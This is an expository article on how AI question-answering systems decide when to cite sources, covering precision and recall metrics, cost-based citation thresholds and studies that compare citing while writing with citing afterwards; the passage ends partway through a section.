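# Conservative and eager citation in AI question answering: the trade-off between precision and recall

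## How AI answers cite sources, and how citation errors are counted

Conservative and eager citation are two ways for an AI system to decide when to cite a source for a statement. The systems retrieve documents, use them to write an answer in prose, and mark individual sentences with links or numbers that lead to those documents. They include search engines that write answers, chatbots with web access, and "deep research" agents that produce long reports. A conservative system cites a source only when its confidence that the source supports the statement is high. An eager system adds a citation whenever a plausible source is available. The conservative system makes fewer false citations than the eager one but leaves more statements uncited. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

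AI systems that cite sources usually use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component picks passages from a large collection and a language model receives them with the question and writes the answer. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) give the example question "When did the US break away from England?" The collection is Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One of the answer's two sentences dates the declaration of independence to July 2, 1776, and cites two passages; the other dates the Treaty of Paris to September 3, 1783, and cites one.

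Each of those sentences makes a claim, meaning one checkable factual statement. Most studies treat each sentence as one claim, which is convenient but slightly inaccurate. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give the example "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", which contains two claims and may need a source for each.

A source supports a claim when a reader could confirm all of it from that source alone. Liu and colleagues told their annotators to put "According to the cited pages" in front of the sentence and ask whether it still holds. A passage that mentions the Treaty of Paris without its date only partially supports the treaty sentence. Support is separate from truth, so a passage that gives July 2, the day Congress voted for independence, supports the first sentence even if the reader believes the correct date is July 4.

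Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service that lets developers adjust how eagerly it cites. The service compares a finished text with a set of supplied sources and attaches citations where it finds support. Developers set a citation threshold between 0 and 1, with 0.6 as the default, and a higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. The service does not cite sources for a sentence they only partly support. For example, given two passages about the film *Titanic*, it attaches no citation to a sentence that names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the film's stars, although Winslet was in it.

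### Two rules that both pass for strict

People who ask for "strict" citation can mean either of two rules, which have opposite effects. Some mean a citation requirement, under which every factual claim must carry a citation. Others mean a support requirement, under which every citation must point to a source that supports the claim. If a model has written a sentence and has only a passage that weakly supports it, the easiest way to meet a citation requirement is to cite the passage anyway, so this rule encourages eager citation. A support requirement encourages conservative citation, because the model can easily comply by leaving the sentence uncited.

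Liu and colleagues apply the citation requirement strictly. They want a source for every generated statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because generated statements may be wrong and what is obvious to one reader may be new to another. They exempt little besides a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. The Google Cloud service applies the support requirement, and it flags a sentence like "Here is what I found." as needing no check.

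A developer can impose both rules, but then the answer cannot include a claim that no source supports. The system has to find a better source, rewrite the claim or delete it.

### What can happen to a claim

If the passage cited for the treaty sentence gives the date, the citation is supported. If the passage exists but is about a battle of the war, the citation is false although its source is real. If the citation leads to a book that doesn't exist, it is false because its source is invented. The sentence may also have no citation. A system that can cite only the passages it retrieved has little opportunity to invent a source, but the risk is greater when a model writes references from memory.

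Invented sources are hard to count, and studies define them differently. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which describes a system that writes literature surveys, uses a separate "valid citation ratio". This measure counts a reference as false if databases of papers cannot parse it, so a real paper with a garbled reference may be counted as invented. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) asked librarians to rate "citation hallucination", which they defined to include both fabricated sources and sources outside the dataset's own reference collection. Under this definition, a real paper missing from that collection counts as a hallucination.

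Automated counts of citation errors can be far off. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audits an automated count that had found 17.0% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers to be phantoms. The re-audit classed thirteen references as fabricated or likely fabricated, nine of them in papers from which the first count had extracted no citations.

Uncited sentences also vary. Some make claims that an available source supports, so the missing citation is an omission. Others make claims that no available source supports, and others are pleasantries or transitions that need no source. Much of the disagreement about how to measure recall is about which of these cases should count against the system.

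### The formulas

Three ratios do most of the work.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct citations}}{\text{citations given}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correctly cited claims}}{\text{claims that should be cited}}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims with any citation, right or wrong}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. Six have one citation each, and the cited source supports the claim in five of those six. Precision is 5/6, or about 0.83, and coverage is 6/10. If all ten claims needed a citation, recall is 5/10.

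When each cited claim has one citation, recall over all claims equals precision times coverage, the share of claims that have a citation. If an answer makes 10 claims, cites sources for 6 of them and gets 5 of those citations right, its recall is 5/6 × 6/10 = 5/10. A system that withholds its doubtful citations lowers its coverage, and it raises its precision if those citations are wrong more often than the ones it keeps. Recall falls only to the extent that the withheld citations were correct.

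Researchers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score called F1, their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. The general form, F-beta, adds a weight β that sets how much recall matters relative to precision.

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The ten-claim answer, with recall at 5/10, has an F1 of 0.625. Setting β to 0.5, which favours precision, raises the same answer's score to about 0.74, while setting it to 2, which favours recall, lowers it to about 0.54. Reporting F1 is therefore a choice to weight precision and recall equally.

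The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations for which the US standards institute NIST supplies human assessors, gives half marks to a citation that partly supports its sentence. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, illustrate this with a three-sentence answer in which one sentence has a partly supporting citation, one has a fully supporting citation and one has no citation. The citations score 1.5 in total. Precision is 1.5 divided by the two citations, or 0.75, and recall is 1.5 divided by the three sentences, or 0.5. The uncited sentence counts as unsupported in recall and is left out of precision. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, by Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), explains that precision penalises overcitation and recall penalises undercitation. In that study,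 human and machine judges gave the same grade in only 56% of cases when the humans worked from scratch. Both looked at only the first citation of each sentence, so precision and recall are equal when every sentence has a citation, and any gap between them comes from uncited sentences.

### Dropping the citation or dropping the claim

When a check finds that a citation is false, the system can remove only the citation or remove the sentence as well. In the ten-claim answer, removing only the citation raises precision from 5/6 to 5/5 and leaves recall at 5/10. Removing the sentence too gives the same precision but raises recall to 5/9, because the answer now has nine claims. This scores higher, even though the answer loses a claim that may well have been true.

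*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote cited sentences, used a smaller model to label each pair of sentence and source, and deleted the citations labelled as giving no support. On the team's own development measurements, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926 while recall stayed at 0.731. The steady recall is only limited reassurance, because a sentence whose only citation was worthless scores zero both before and after the deletion. In the file the team submitted, 1,948 of 8,003 answer units (24.3%) had no citation left, though the sentences themselves stayed in the text. Irankhah and colleagues suggest that a future version might revise such sentences to fit a source, but citation precision and recall alone could not judge those revisions.

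Citation precision and recall also don't measure whether an answer is useful. Gao and colleagues tested a cheat in which the answer is the first two sentences of the top search result, cited to that result. It scored 98.7% on both measures but contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT, whose citation recall was 73.6%. Any comparison of strict and lax citation therefore also needs to measure the answer's content.

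### The ALCE benchmark and a complaint about it

That cheat was a test of ALCE, the benchmark Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023. The models they evaluated are long out of date, but later studies still use ALCE's two citation scores, often without defining them.

ALCE scores recall statement by statement. A statement gets 1 if it has at least one citation and all its cited passages, joined together, entail it; otherwise it gets 0. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another decides whether the passages entail the statement. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.

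Precision is scored separately for each citation. A citation scores 1 if its statement has recall 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant when its passage cannot support the statement alone and the remaining cited passages still support it. If the cited passages together fail to support a statement, every citation on it therefore scores 0, even one that supports half of the statement.

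Precision can be misleadingly low when cited sources overlap. Suppose a sentence claims that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and it cites three passages. Passages A and B both cover heart health, and passage C covers cholesterol. Together they support the sentence, so recall is 1. But A counts as irrelevant because it cannot support the whole sentence alone, and B and C support it without A. B counts as irrelevant for the same reason. Only C counts as relevant, so precision is 1/3. Yet removing both A and B would leave the claim about heart health unsupported.

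Gao and colleagues admit the flaw in an appendix and explain that no model at the time could reliably recognise partial support. Human annotators agreed with only 66.1% of the score's "irrelevant" flags.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* that ALCE penalizes answers too heavily for extra citations and for uncited sentences that need no citation, such as "Humans can walk but cannot fly" or an announcement of what the answer will cover next. In their revised precision measure, a citation counts as relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if some of the other citations together support the statement only when it is added. In the cycling example, A and C together support the statement, as do B and C, so all three citations count as relevant. For recall, they exclude a statement from the average if it has no citation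 and the retrieved passages, taken together, do not entail it.

The choice of rule can change how models rank. On ELI5, a set of how and why questions from Reddit, GPT-3.5-turbo had a precision of 24.87% under the ALCE rule, the lowest of the seven models that Qian and colleagues prompted with examples. Under the revised rule, the same answers scored 47.24%, the third highest. Recall rose far less, from 23.33% to 25.01%. The revised rule was meant to be more forgiving, but it did not always raise precision. On another dataset, WebGLM-QA, the precision of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model fell from 82.98% to 77.80%.

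The fix to precision seems right for readers who like corroboration and wrong for those who want one good source per claim. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this and report both versions. The fix to recall is more doubtful, because a claim that the model made up and left uncited also has no support in the retrieved passages, so it is excluded from the average along with the pleasantries. A conservative system could make any number of baseless claims without citations and not lower its recall. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a source for every statement about the world, though their rule also penalizes uncited common-sense statements.

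### Three denominators for recall

The disagreement over exempt sentences is about the denominator of recall, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way. The ten-claim answer discussed earlier has five supported citations, so its recall is 5/10 if every claim counts. If the available sources could support only seven of the ten claims, a critic may fairly say that only those seven should count, which makes recall 5/7. If the evaluators instead have a reference list of eight sources that a good answer should cite, and the answer cites five of them, recall is 5/8.

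| What goes in the denominator | Recall | F1, with precision at 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims in the answer | 5/10 = 0.500 | 0.625 |
| The seven claims that an available source supports | 5/7 = 0.714 | 0.769 |
| The eight sources on a reference list | 5/8 = 0.625 | 0.714 |

When recall is calculated over all claims, every unsourced claim lowers the score, including those for which the search component found nothing. When it is calculated over supportable claims, only omissions and citations to the wrong source lower the score, which isolates the decision whether to cite. The revised recall of Qian and colleagues is close to this second measure, but it also counts an unsupportable claim if the claim carries a citation. Recall against a reference list measures whether the system found the sources that somebody else chose. Matching the list doesn't show that a citation supports its sentence,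 and a source that fully supports the sentence may be missing from the list.

Different citation measures often share the same names. In *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, Schreieder, Schopf and Färber surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found 300 different metrics. "Citation precision" and "citation recall" referred to support by the cited text in 33 studies and to agreement with a gold-standard list of sources in six. The terms can be unclear even within a single paper. Saxena and colleagues define recall as the fraction of ground-truth citations retrieved, and coverage as the proportion of ground-truth citations present in the response. These must be different measures, though their definitions sound the same, because on one dataset they report coverage of 27% and a harmonic mean of precision and recall of 94%, which requires recall of at least 88%.

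The choice of denominator can change the results greatly, as *ReportBench* (2025) shows. It had research agents write reports on the topics of published academic surveys. OpenAI's Deep Research agent achieved a reference recall of only 0.033 against the surveys' own reference lists, but 78.87% of the statements that carried a citation in the same reports agreed with their source. The agent cited about ten references per report, of which 38.5% were on the survey's list. Taken at face value, these averages imply lists of somewhat more than a hundred papers, so recall would have been below 0.1 even if all ten references had been on the list.

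When recall is measured against the papers that experts cited, the simplest way to raise it is to cite more. *TaxoBench* (2026) compares the papers that agents find with those that experts cited. The best of its original seven agents reached 20.92% recall. The best of three newer agents tested later reached 25.14%, but the gain came mainly from longer lists of papers, which lowered precision. An eager system can therefore score higher on recall without matching claims to sources any better.

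Human reference lists are an imperfect standard for judging citations. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) scored these lists for semantic relevance to the topic and found that they fell well below the top ten and top hundred papers that AI ranking methods picked. Authors leave out good papers for many reasons, and when an AI answer cites one of those papers, the citation is counted as an error under the reference-list method even if the paper fully supports the claim.

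## Theory: when a doubtful citation is worth attaching

Precision and recall count two kinds of error, but they don't settle which kind is worse. A system with a doubtful citation has to take a position on that. Let *F* be the cost of a false citation, *M* the cost of an omission, and *p* the probability that the source supports the claim. A system that attaches the citation pays *F* with probability 1 − *p*. A system that leaves the claim uncited pays *M* with probability *p*, because an omission occurs only where the source would have supported the claim. Attaching the citation is cheaper when

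$$(1-p)F < pM, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold depends only on how harmful a false citation is relative to an omission. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and if a false citation is four times as harmful, it is 0.8. The default of 0.6 in Google Cloud's citation service would fit a ratio of 1.5 to 1 if its scores were true probabilities.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives a threshold of this kind for any yes-or-no decision in which one error is worse than the other. The best choice can go against the more likely outcome. A bank, for example, may sensibly refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, if a wrong citation is four times as bad as a missing one, a system should withhold a citation that has a 75% chance of being right.

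### Ten claims at two prices

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the system has one candidate source for each. The probabilities that the sources support their claims are 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. These add up to 7.2, which is the expected number of supportable claims. The table sets the penalty for an omission at 1 and calculates recall over supportable claims. Each ratio is one expected count divided by another.

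| Claims cited | False citations | Omissions | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss at 1 to 1 | Loss at 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.80 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 2.80 | 11.20 |
| First eight | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 2.10 | 6.45 |
| First five | 0.40 | 2.60 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 4.20 |
| None | 0 | 7.20 | – | 0 | 0 | 7.20 | 7.20 |

With a threshold of 0.8, only the first five claims are cited. If a wrong citation counts four times as much as a missing correct one, the expected loss is 0.4 × 4 + 2.6 = 4.2. Citing all ten claims gives an expected loss of 2.8 × 4 = 11.2, which is worse than the 7.2 from citing nothing.

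A developer needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is than a missing one. Any ratio between 3 to 1 and about 5.7 to 1 puts the threshold between 0.75 and 0.85, where citing the first five claims is still best. If the two errors are equally bad, citing the first eight is best, and even citing all ten is slightly better than citing five.

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. The German credit dataset, a collection of loan applications, came with a cost of 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a defaulter, even though a refusal leaves the bank's cash the same in both cases. Omission costs have a similar flaw, since an uncited sentence looks the same to its reader whether or not a source existed. It is therefore cleaner to treat *M* as the value that a correct citation would have added. Citing the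 first five claims then gains 4.6 − 1.6 = 3.0, citing all ten loses 4.0, and citing none gains nothing. The threshold and the ranking stay the same.

### Chow's reject option

An older version of the rule comes from pattern recognition, in which a machine assigns an input, such as a printed character, to one of several classes. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes when such a machine should decline to classify. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state Chow's rule as rejecting the input if the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the threshold is 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost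 of 0.2, for which the machine should classify only if that probability is above 0.8.

Chow's machine pays for every rejection, including those where its best guess would have been wrong. The citation rule charges only for omissions. One formula covers both if *V* is the cost of leaving a claim uncited when the source does not support it:

$$p > \frac{F-V}{F-V+M} \qquad (V < F)$$

Setting *V* to zero gives the citation rule. Setting *V* equal to *M* means every uncited claim carries the same penalty, which gives Chow's threshold. When *F* is four times *M*, this threshold is 0.75 instead of 0.8. If *V* is as large as *F*, as when a citation requirement penalizes an uncited claim as heavily as a false citation, the system should attach a citation however weak the source is.

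Raising the threshold also brings diminishing returns, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes about Chow's trade-off. Among the ten claims, withholding the two weakest citations avoids 1.35 false citations and creates 0.65 omissions. Withholding the next three avoids only 1.05 more false citations and creates another 1.95 omissions.

### Why F1 favours eager citation

Citing all ten claims has an F1 of 0.84, and citing only the first five has an F1 of 0.75. A developer who chose between these policies by F1 would therefore cite all ten, even though the expected loss is 11.2, compared with 4.2 for citing the first five.

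The reason is a short piece of arithmetic. Let *T* be the expected number of correct citations, *C* the number of citations given and *A* the expected number of supportable claims. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{C+A}$$

Adding a citation with probability *p* of support adds 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if the ratio of the two additions, 2*p*, is greater than the current F1. The threshold for *p* at the maximum is therefore half the best F1, and it can't exceed 0.5 because F1 can't exceed 1. For the ten claims, citing the first eight gives the best F1, 0.862. The threshold is then 0.431, which lies between the eighth claim's probability of 0.55 and the ninth's of 0.40.

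This result comes from Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, who credit others with an earlier and more complicated derivation of the case in which the scores are true probabilities. Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues, in *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, derive the threshold for a whole family of measures. For F-beta it is

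$$\frac{\text{best } F_\beta}{1+\beta^2}$$

Koyejo and colleagues also cover the extremes. A system that maximises recall alone has a threshold of zero, so it cites everything, while one that maximises precision alone cites only the claims it has most confidence in.

Replacing F1 with F-beta and choosing β to match the costs still sets the threshold too low for any system that makes mistakes. F-beta counts an omission β² times as much as a false citation, so if a false citation costs four times as much as an omission, the matching β is 0.5. For the ten claims, this gives a threshold of 0.69 instead of 0.8, and the system cites six claims. When β² equals *M*/*F*, the F-beta threshold is the cost threshold multiplied by the best score, which is below 1 if the system makes mistakes. Selecting only the first five claims requires a β of about 0.3.

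*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains the gap. The shortfall 1 − F-beta is a weighted sum of errors divided by a quantity that grows with the number of positive decisions, which here are the citations given. When both kinds of error are weighted equally, citing all ten claims gives a loss of 2.8 and citing five gives a loss of 3.0. F1 divides these nearly equal losses by 17.2 and 12.2, so the shortfall is 0.16 for the eager system and 0.25 for the conservative one.

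*Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet, 2015) expresses the same result as a pair of error weights. Maximising F1 is equivalent to minimising total penalties when each false positive is weighted at half the best F1 and each false negative at one minus that. For the ten claims, the weights are 0.431 for a false citation and 0.569 for an omission. A developer who tunes for F1 therefore treats an omission as about 1.3 times as bad as a false citation, probably without meaning to. The paper also distinguishes the F1 of expected counts, used here, from the average F1 over all possible outcomes. If errors are independent, the average F1 is about 0.83 for citing all ten claims and 0.76 for citing five, so citing all ten still ranks higher.

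The F1 threshold also makes the decision about one item depend on the other items, which Lipton and colleagues call the batch observation. The claim at 0.40 goes uncited among these ten. In a badly sourced answer where all ten claims are at 0.40, the best F1 is 0.57 and the threshold falls to 0.29, so that claim and all the others get citations. Lipton and colleagues prove that a classifier that can't tell its items apart maximises expected F1 by labelling them all positive. In their case study, which assigned 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, a system with no useful evidence about rare labels would have to apply them frequently to maximise the average F1 per label.

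Developers report their progress in F1. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) mentions a fine-tuning method that raised citation F1 by 34.1 points. Such a gain could come from better matching of sources to claims, a more eager threshold, or both, and readers would need the separate error counts to tell which.

### When the assumptions fail

The decision rule needs calibrated probabilities: of the claims a system rates at 0.8, about 80% should have support. Suppose a verifier (a model or person that judges support) rates a claim at 0.85 when the true probability is 0.70. If an unsupported citation is weighted four times as heavily as a missing one, the system cites the claim. The expected loss is then 1.2, compared with 0.7 for leaving the claim uncited.

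This overconfidence is unlikely to be uniform across passages. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested language models as checkers of legal citations by planting errors in court opinions. The models caught 94.8% to 99.8% of the easy errors, in which the citation pointed to the wrong case, but only 36.5% to 60.6% of the hardest, in which it pointed to the wrong place in the right case. They often mistook topical overlap for support. A verifier with this weakness inflates its scores most for passages on the right topic, which are most of what a search engine retrieves.

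A single threshold can't correct errors that vary by type of claim. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, make this point about Chow's rule, which is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. They gave each class its own threshold and tested this with two classifiers that identified five types of land cover in optical and radar remote-sensing images of English farmland. The separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same test data they used for the comparison, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust, so the experiment is weaker than the argument for separate thresholds. When scores rank items correctly but are too extreme, Elkan suggests the simpler remedy of finding the best cut-off from data.

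The threshold for citing each claim is the same whether or not errors are independent, because expected losses add up either way. But linked errors come in clusters. If the errors in the first five citations are independent, there is a 66% chance that all five are right and about a one-in-a-million chance that all five are wrong. If the claims rest on the same misread report and their errors overlap as much as their individual probabilities allow, those chances become 85% and 2%. The expected number of false citations is 0.4 in both cases, so a rule based on expected losses rates the two answers as equally good. That is a mistake if one false citation is enough to discredit an answer, or if five together do far more than five times the harm of one.

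Costs also differ from claim to claim. In Elkan's credit card example, the cost of approving a fraudulent payment is the size of the payment. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies by item, and the citation rule can be adapted in the same way. If the claim at 0.90 is a drug dose for which a false citation costs 19 times as much as an omission, its threshold is 0.95 and it should not be cited. A film's release date at 0.65, with equal costs, has a threshold of 0.50 and should be cited. A single threshold could not cite the less confident claim without also citing the more confident one.

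The last assumption is that readers recognise an uncited claim as uncited. They may think that the next citation in the paragraph covers it, or trust it because the sentences around it have sources. An unsupported claim then does harm even without a citation, so *V* is above zero. With *F* at 4, *M* at 1 and *V* at 2, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.67. Under the formula, more of the doubtful citations are worth attaching, because leaving a claim uncited now does more harm. A better response would be to mark the claim as unsourced, which reduces *V*, or to do something other than cite it or leave it as it is.

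### Hedging, searching again and dropping the claim

Adding actions doesn't change the principle. The system estimates the expected cost of each action and takes the cheapest.

A hedged citation includes a warning that the source may not fully support the claim. Suppose the warning halves the loss from a false citation, from 4 to 2, but removes a fifth of the value of a correct one. The expected loss from a hedged citation is then 0.2*p* + 2(1 − *p*). This is lower than the loss from a plain citation when *p* is below 0.91, and lower than the loss from leaving the claim uncited when *p* is above 0.71. The system would cite the first three of the ten claims plainly, hedge the next three and leave four uncited, for a total loss of 3.95 instead of 4.2. This small reduction disappears if readers ignore the warning.

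The system can also weaken the claim itself. If the source states only that a treaty followed the end of the fighting, it supports a sentence with that wording but not one with an exact date. The weaker sentence raises *p* but gives the reader less information.

Searching again takes time and money. It is closest to the original purpose of rejection in pattern recognition, where, as Fumera and colleagues explain, rejected items typically go to a more sophisticated procedure such as manual classification. If a second look settled with certainty whether the source supports the claim, it would remove the whole expected loss, which is the smaller of (1 − *p*)*F* and *pM*. When the ratio of *F* to *M* is 4 to 1, a check is worth 0.08 for the claim at 0.98, 0.75 for the claim at 0.75 and 0.25 for the claim at 0.25. The value peaks at the threshold, where citing and not citing have the same expected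 loss. If each check adds 0.5 to the loss, the system should check only the four claims from 0.85 down to 0.55. Real checks are less reliable and so worth less, but a new search may also find a different source that does support the claim.

Dropping a claim makes sense only if leaving it in the answer uncited does harm. If *V* is zero, the weakest of the ten claims carries a penalty of only 0.25 when uncited, so deleting it would gain almost nothing. Suppose instead that *V* is 2 and that deleting a claim carries a penalty of 1.5 for the information the reader loses. The system should then drop the claims with *p* of 0.25 and 0.40, leave those at 0.55 and 0.65 uncited, and cite the other six. The penalty for deletion depends on whether the claim is true and useful, which *p* doesn't measure. When no source is at hand, a well-known fact may be more worth keeping than a specific and surprising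 figure.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Developers train and select models by their scores, so a scoring rule with the wrong rewards and penalties can produce the wrong behaviour. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument about question answering in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for abstaining.

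Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering has a positive expected score when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > t$$

This is the citation rule with *M* at 1 and *F* at *t*/(1 − *t*). A target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They argue that an arbitrary target is still useful if stated openly, since a single model can then adapt to all targets.

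Kalai and colleagues point out that their result also holds for models with search, which still gain by guessing whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. The closest counterpart to this incentive in citation comes from scoring on coverage or recall alone. False citations then carry no penalty, so the best strategy is to cite everything. F1 does penalize false citations, but too little for anyone who considers them worse than omissions.

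Withholding a citation is only partly like abstaining from an answer, because the model still makes the claim and leaves out only the evidence for it. Dropping the claim is closer to answering "I don't know."

Experiments on question answering support the view that rewards affect how often models guess, but cast doubt on whether stating a target is enough. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that treated expressing uncertainty the same as a correct answer. The model then abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Taken literally, this reward makes constant abstention the best strategy, because it always earns full marks, yet the model still answered nearly half the questions.

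Penalties in the prompt have had less effect. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for wrong answers until the best policy was to abstain often, but the models still answered almost every question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on the prompt that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a random target for each question, and the model did not adapt its risk-taking to the target. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that models do use their own confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Training a separate model for each penalty has worked better. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models this way to take different levels of risk, and they outperformed a single model trained to handle varying penalties.

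## Experiments on citing while writing versus citing afterwards

In generation-time citation, the model decides whether to cite as it writes each sentence. In post-hoc citation, a separate step adds citations to a draft or checks the ones already in it. Saxena and colleagues compared the two and concluded that generation-time citation favours precision and post-hoc citation favours coverage, but in their main comparison this pattern is clear on only one of four datasets.

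### How each method arrives at a citation

In generation-time citation, the system numbers the retrieved passages and puts them in the prompt with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Uganda and a passage names it. After writing "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model can write an opening bracket to start a citation or a full stop to end the sentence without one. It bases this choice on the prompt and the text so far, and doesn't return to the sentence later.

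A post-hoc system adds citations to a finished draft. For each claim, it searches for matching passages and attaches one if a verifier judges that it supports the claim. Older systems matched words instead of meaning. Qian and colleagues tried to fix this by training a language model to correct the citations without changing the text.

A post-hoc system considers each claim separately, so it is less likely to overlook one. It can also find a source for something the model wrote from memory. Both raise coverage, but they create more chances to attach a passage that only looks relevant.

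In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss found that a model that cites while writing can easily miss a citation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short factual questions, each once with a passage containing the answer and once with an irrelevant passage. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the opening bracket of a citation and a full stop. Corrupting a single critical component could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring one typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Apparently, several conditions must all hold before the model cites, which could explain why systems that cite while writing leave claims uncited. However, they studied only one model and didn't compare it with citing afterwards.

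Citing while writing and citing afterwards can each be eager or conservative, depending on the setup. A model told to end every sentence with a citation will cite eagerly as it writes, and a strict verifier makes post-hoc citation conservative. The TREC system that deleted unsupported citations after writing left nearly a quarter of its answer units uncited.

The difference in computation also varies. Post-hoc citation adds a second stage, as *C²-Cite* (2026) points out, but some generation-time methods also have extra steps. A post-hoc step can also run while the model is still writing. *AGRaME* (2024) describes a tool that adds citations to each sentence as the model produces it. The tool's citations were significantly better than those that models with 4 billion and 7 billion parameters wrote themselves.

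### Eight methods on four datasets

Saxena and colleagues tested eight methods, four that cite while writing and four that cite afterwards. Each group had one method that relied on a prompt alone, one fine-tuned model, one method with retrieval and one more elaborate method. Seven of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B. The elaborate method in the first group, CoT Citation, retrieves evidence and has the model reason step by step as it writes a cited answer. The one in the second group, CEG, repeatedly retrieves evidence, attaches citations and verifies them.

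The four datasets were ALCE, LongBench-Cite (questions about long documents), REASONS (sentences from scientific papers) and FEVER (short factual claims to verify). Most suit only one kind of citation, so the team adapted them. On FEVER, for example, the generation-time methods wrote out the claim with a citation, while the post-hoc methods added a citation to a fixed sentence.

The paper's main score, "citation correctness", is F1. The table gives F1 and then coverage, both as percentages, for the elaborate methods and the methods with retrieval.

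| Dataset | CoT Citation (while writing) | CEG (afterwards) | Retrieval, while writing | Retrieval, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 21 / 37 | 42 / 75 | 32 / 34 | 34 / 62 |
| LongBench-Cite | 12 / 65 | 12 / 78 | 17 / 58 | 9 / 78 |
| REASONS | 27 / 97 | 26 / 99 | 28 / 80 | 27 / 81 |
| FEVER | 94 / 27 | 77 / 74 | 77 / 70 | 67 / 75 |

The paper's main comparisons are between its two elaborate methods, CoT Citation and CEG. On FEVER the trade-off was steep: CoT Citation had 94% correctness and 27% coverage, while CEG had 75% and 74%. (The 75% comes from the paper's text; its results table has 0.766.) On ALCE, CEG had twice the correctness and twice the coverage, so there was no trade-off. The two methods were nearly equal on REASONS, and on LongBench-Cite they differed only in coverage.

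CoT Citation and CEG differ in much more than timing, so comparing the two methods with retrieval is fairer. Citing afterwards gave higher coverage on all four datasets and lower F1 on three. This is the expected trade-off, but it is mild, and on REASONS the differences are only about one point. The generation-time method with retrieval nearly matched CEG on FEVER. The 94% and 27% are therefore results for CoT Citation on one dataset, and weak evidence about generation-time citation in general.

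### What 94% correctness and 27% coverage can mean

The FEVER figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's near-identical definitions of recall and coverage. For CoT Citation, the appendix reports precision of 1.000 and recall of 0.881, but coverage of only 0.272.

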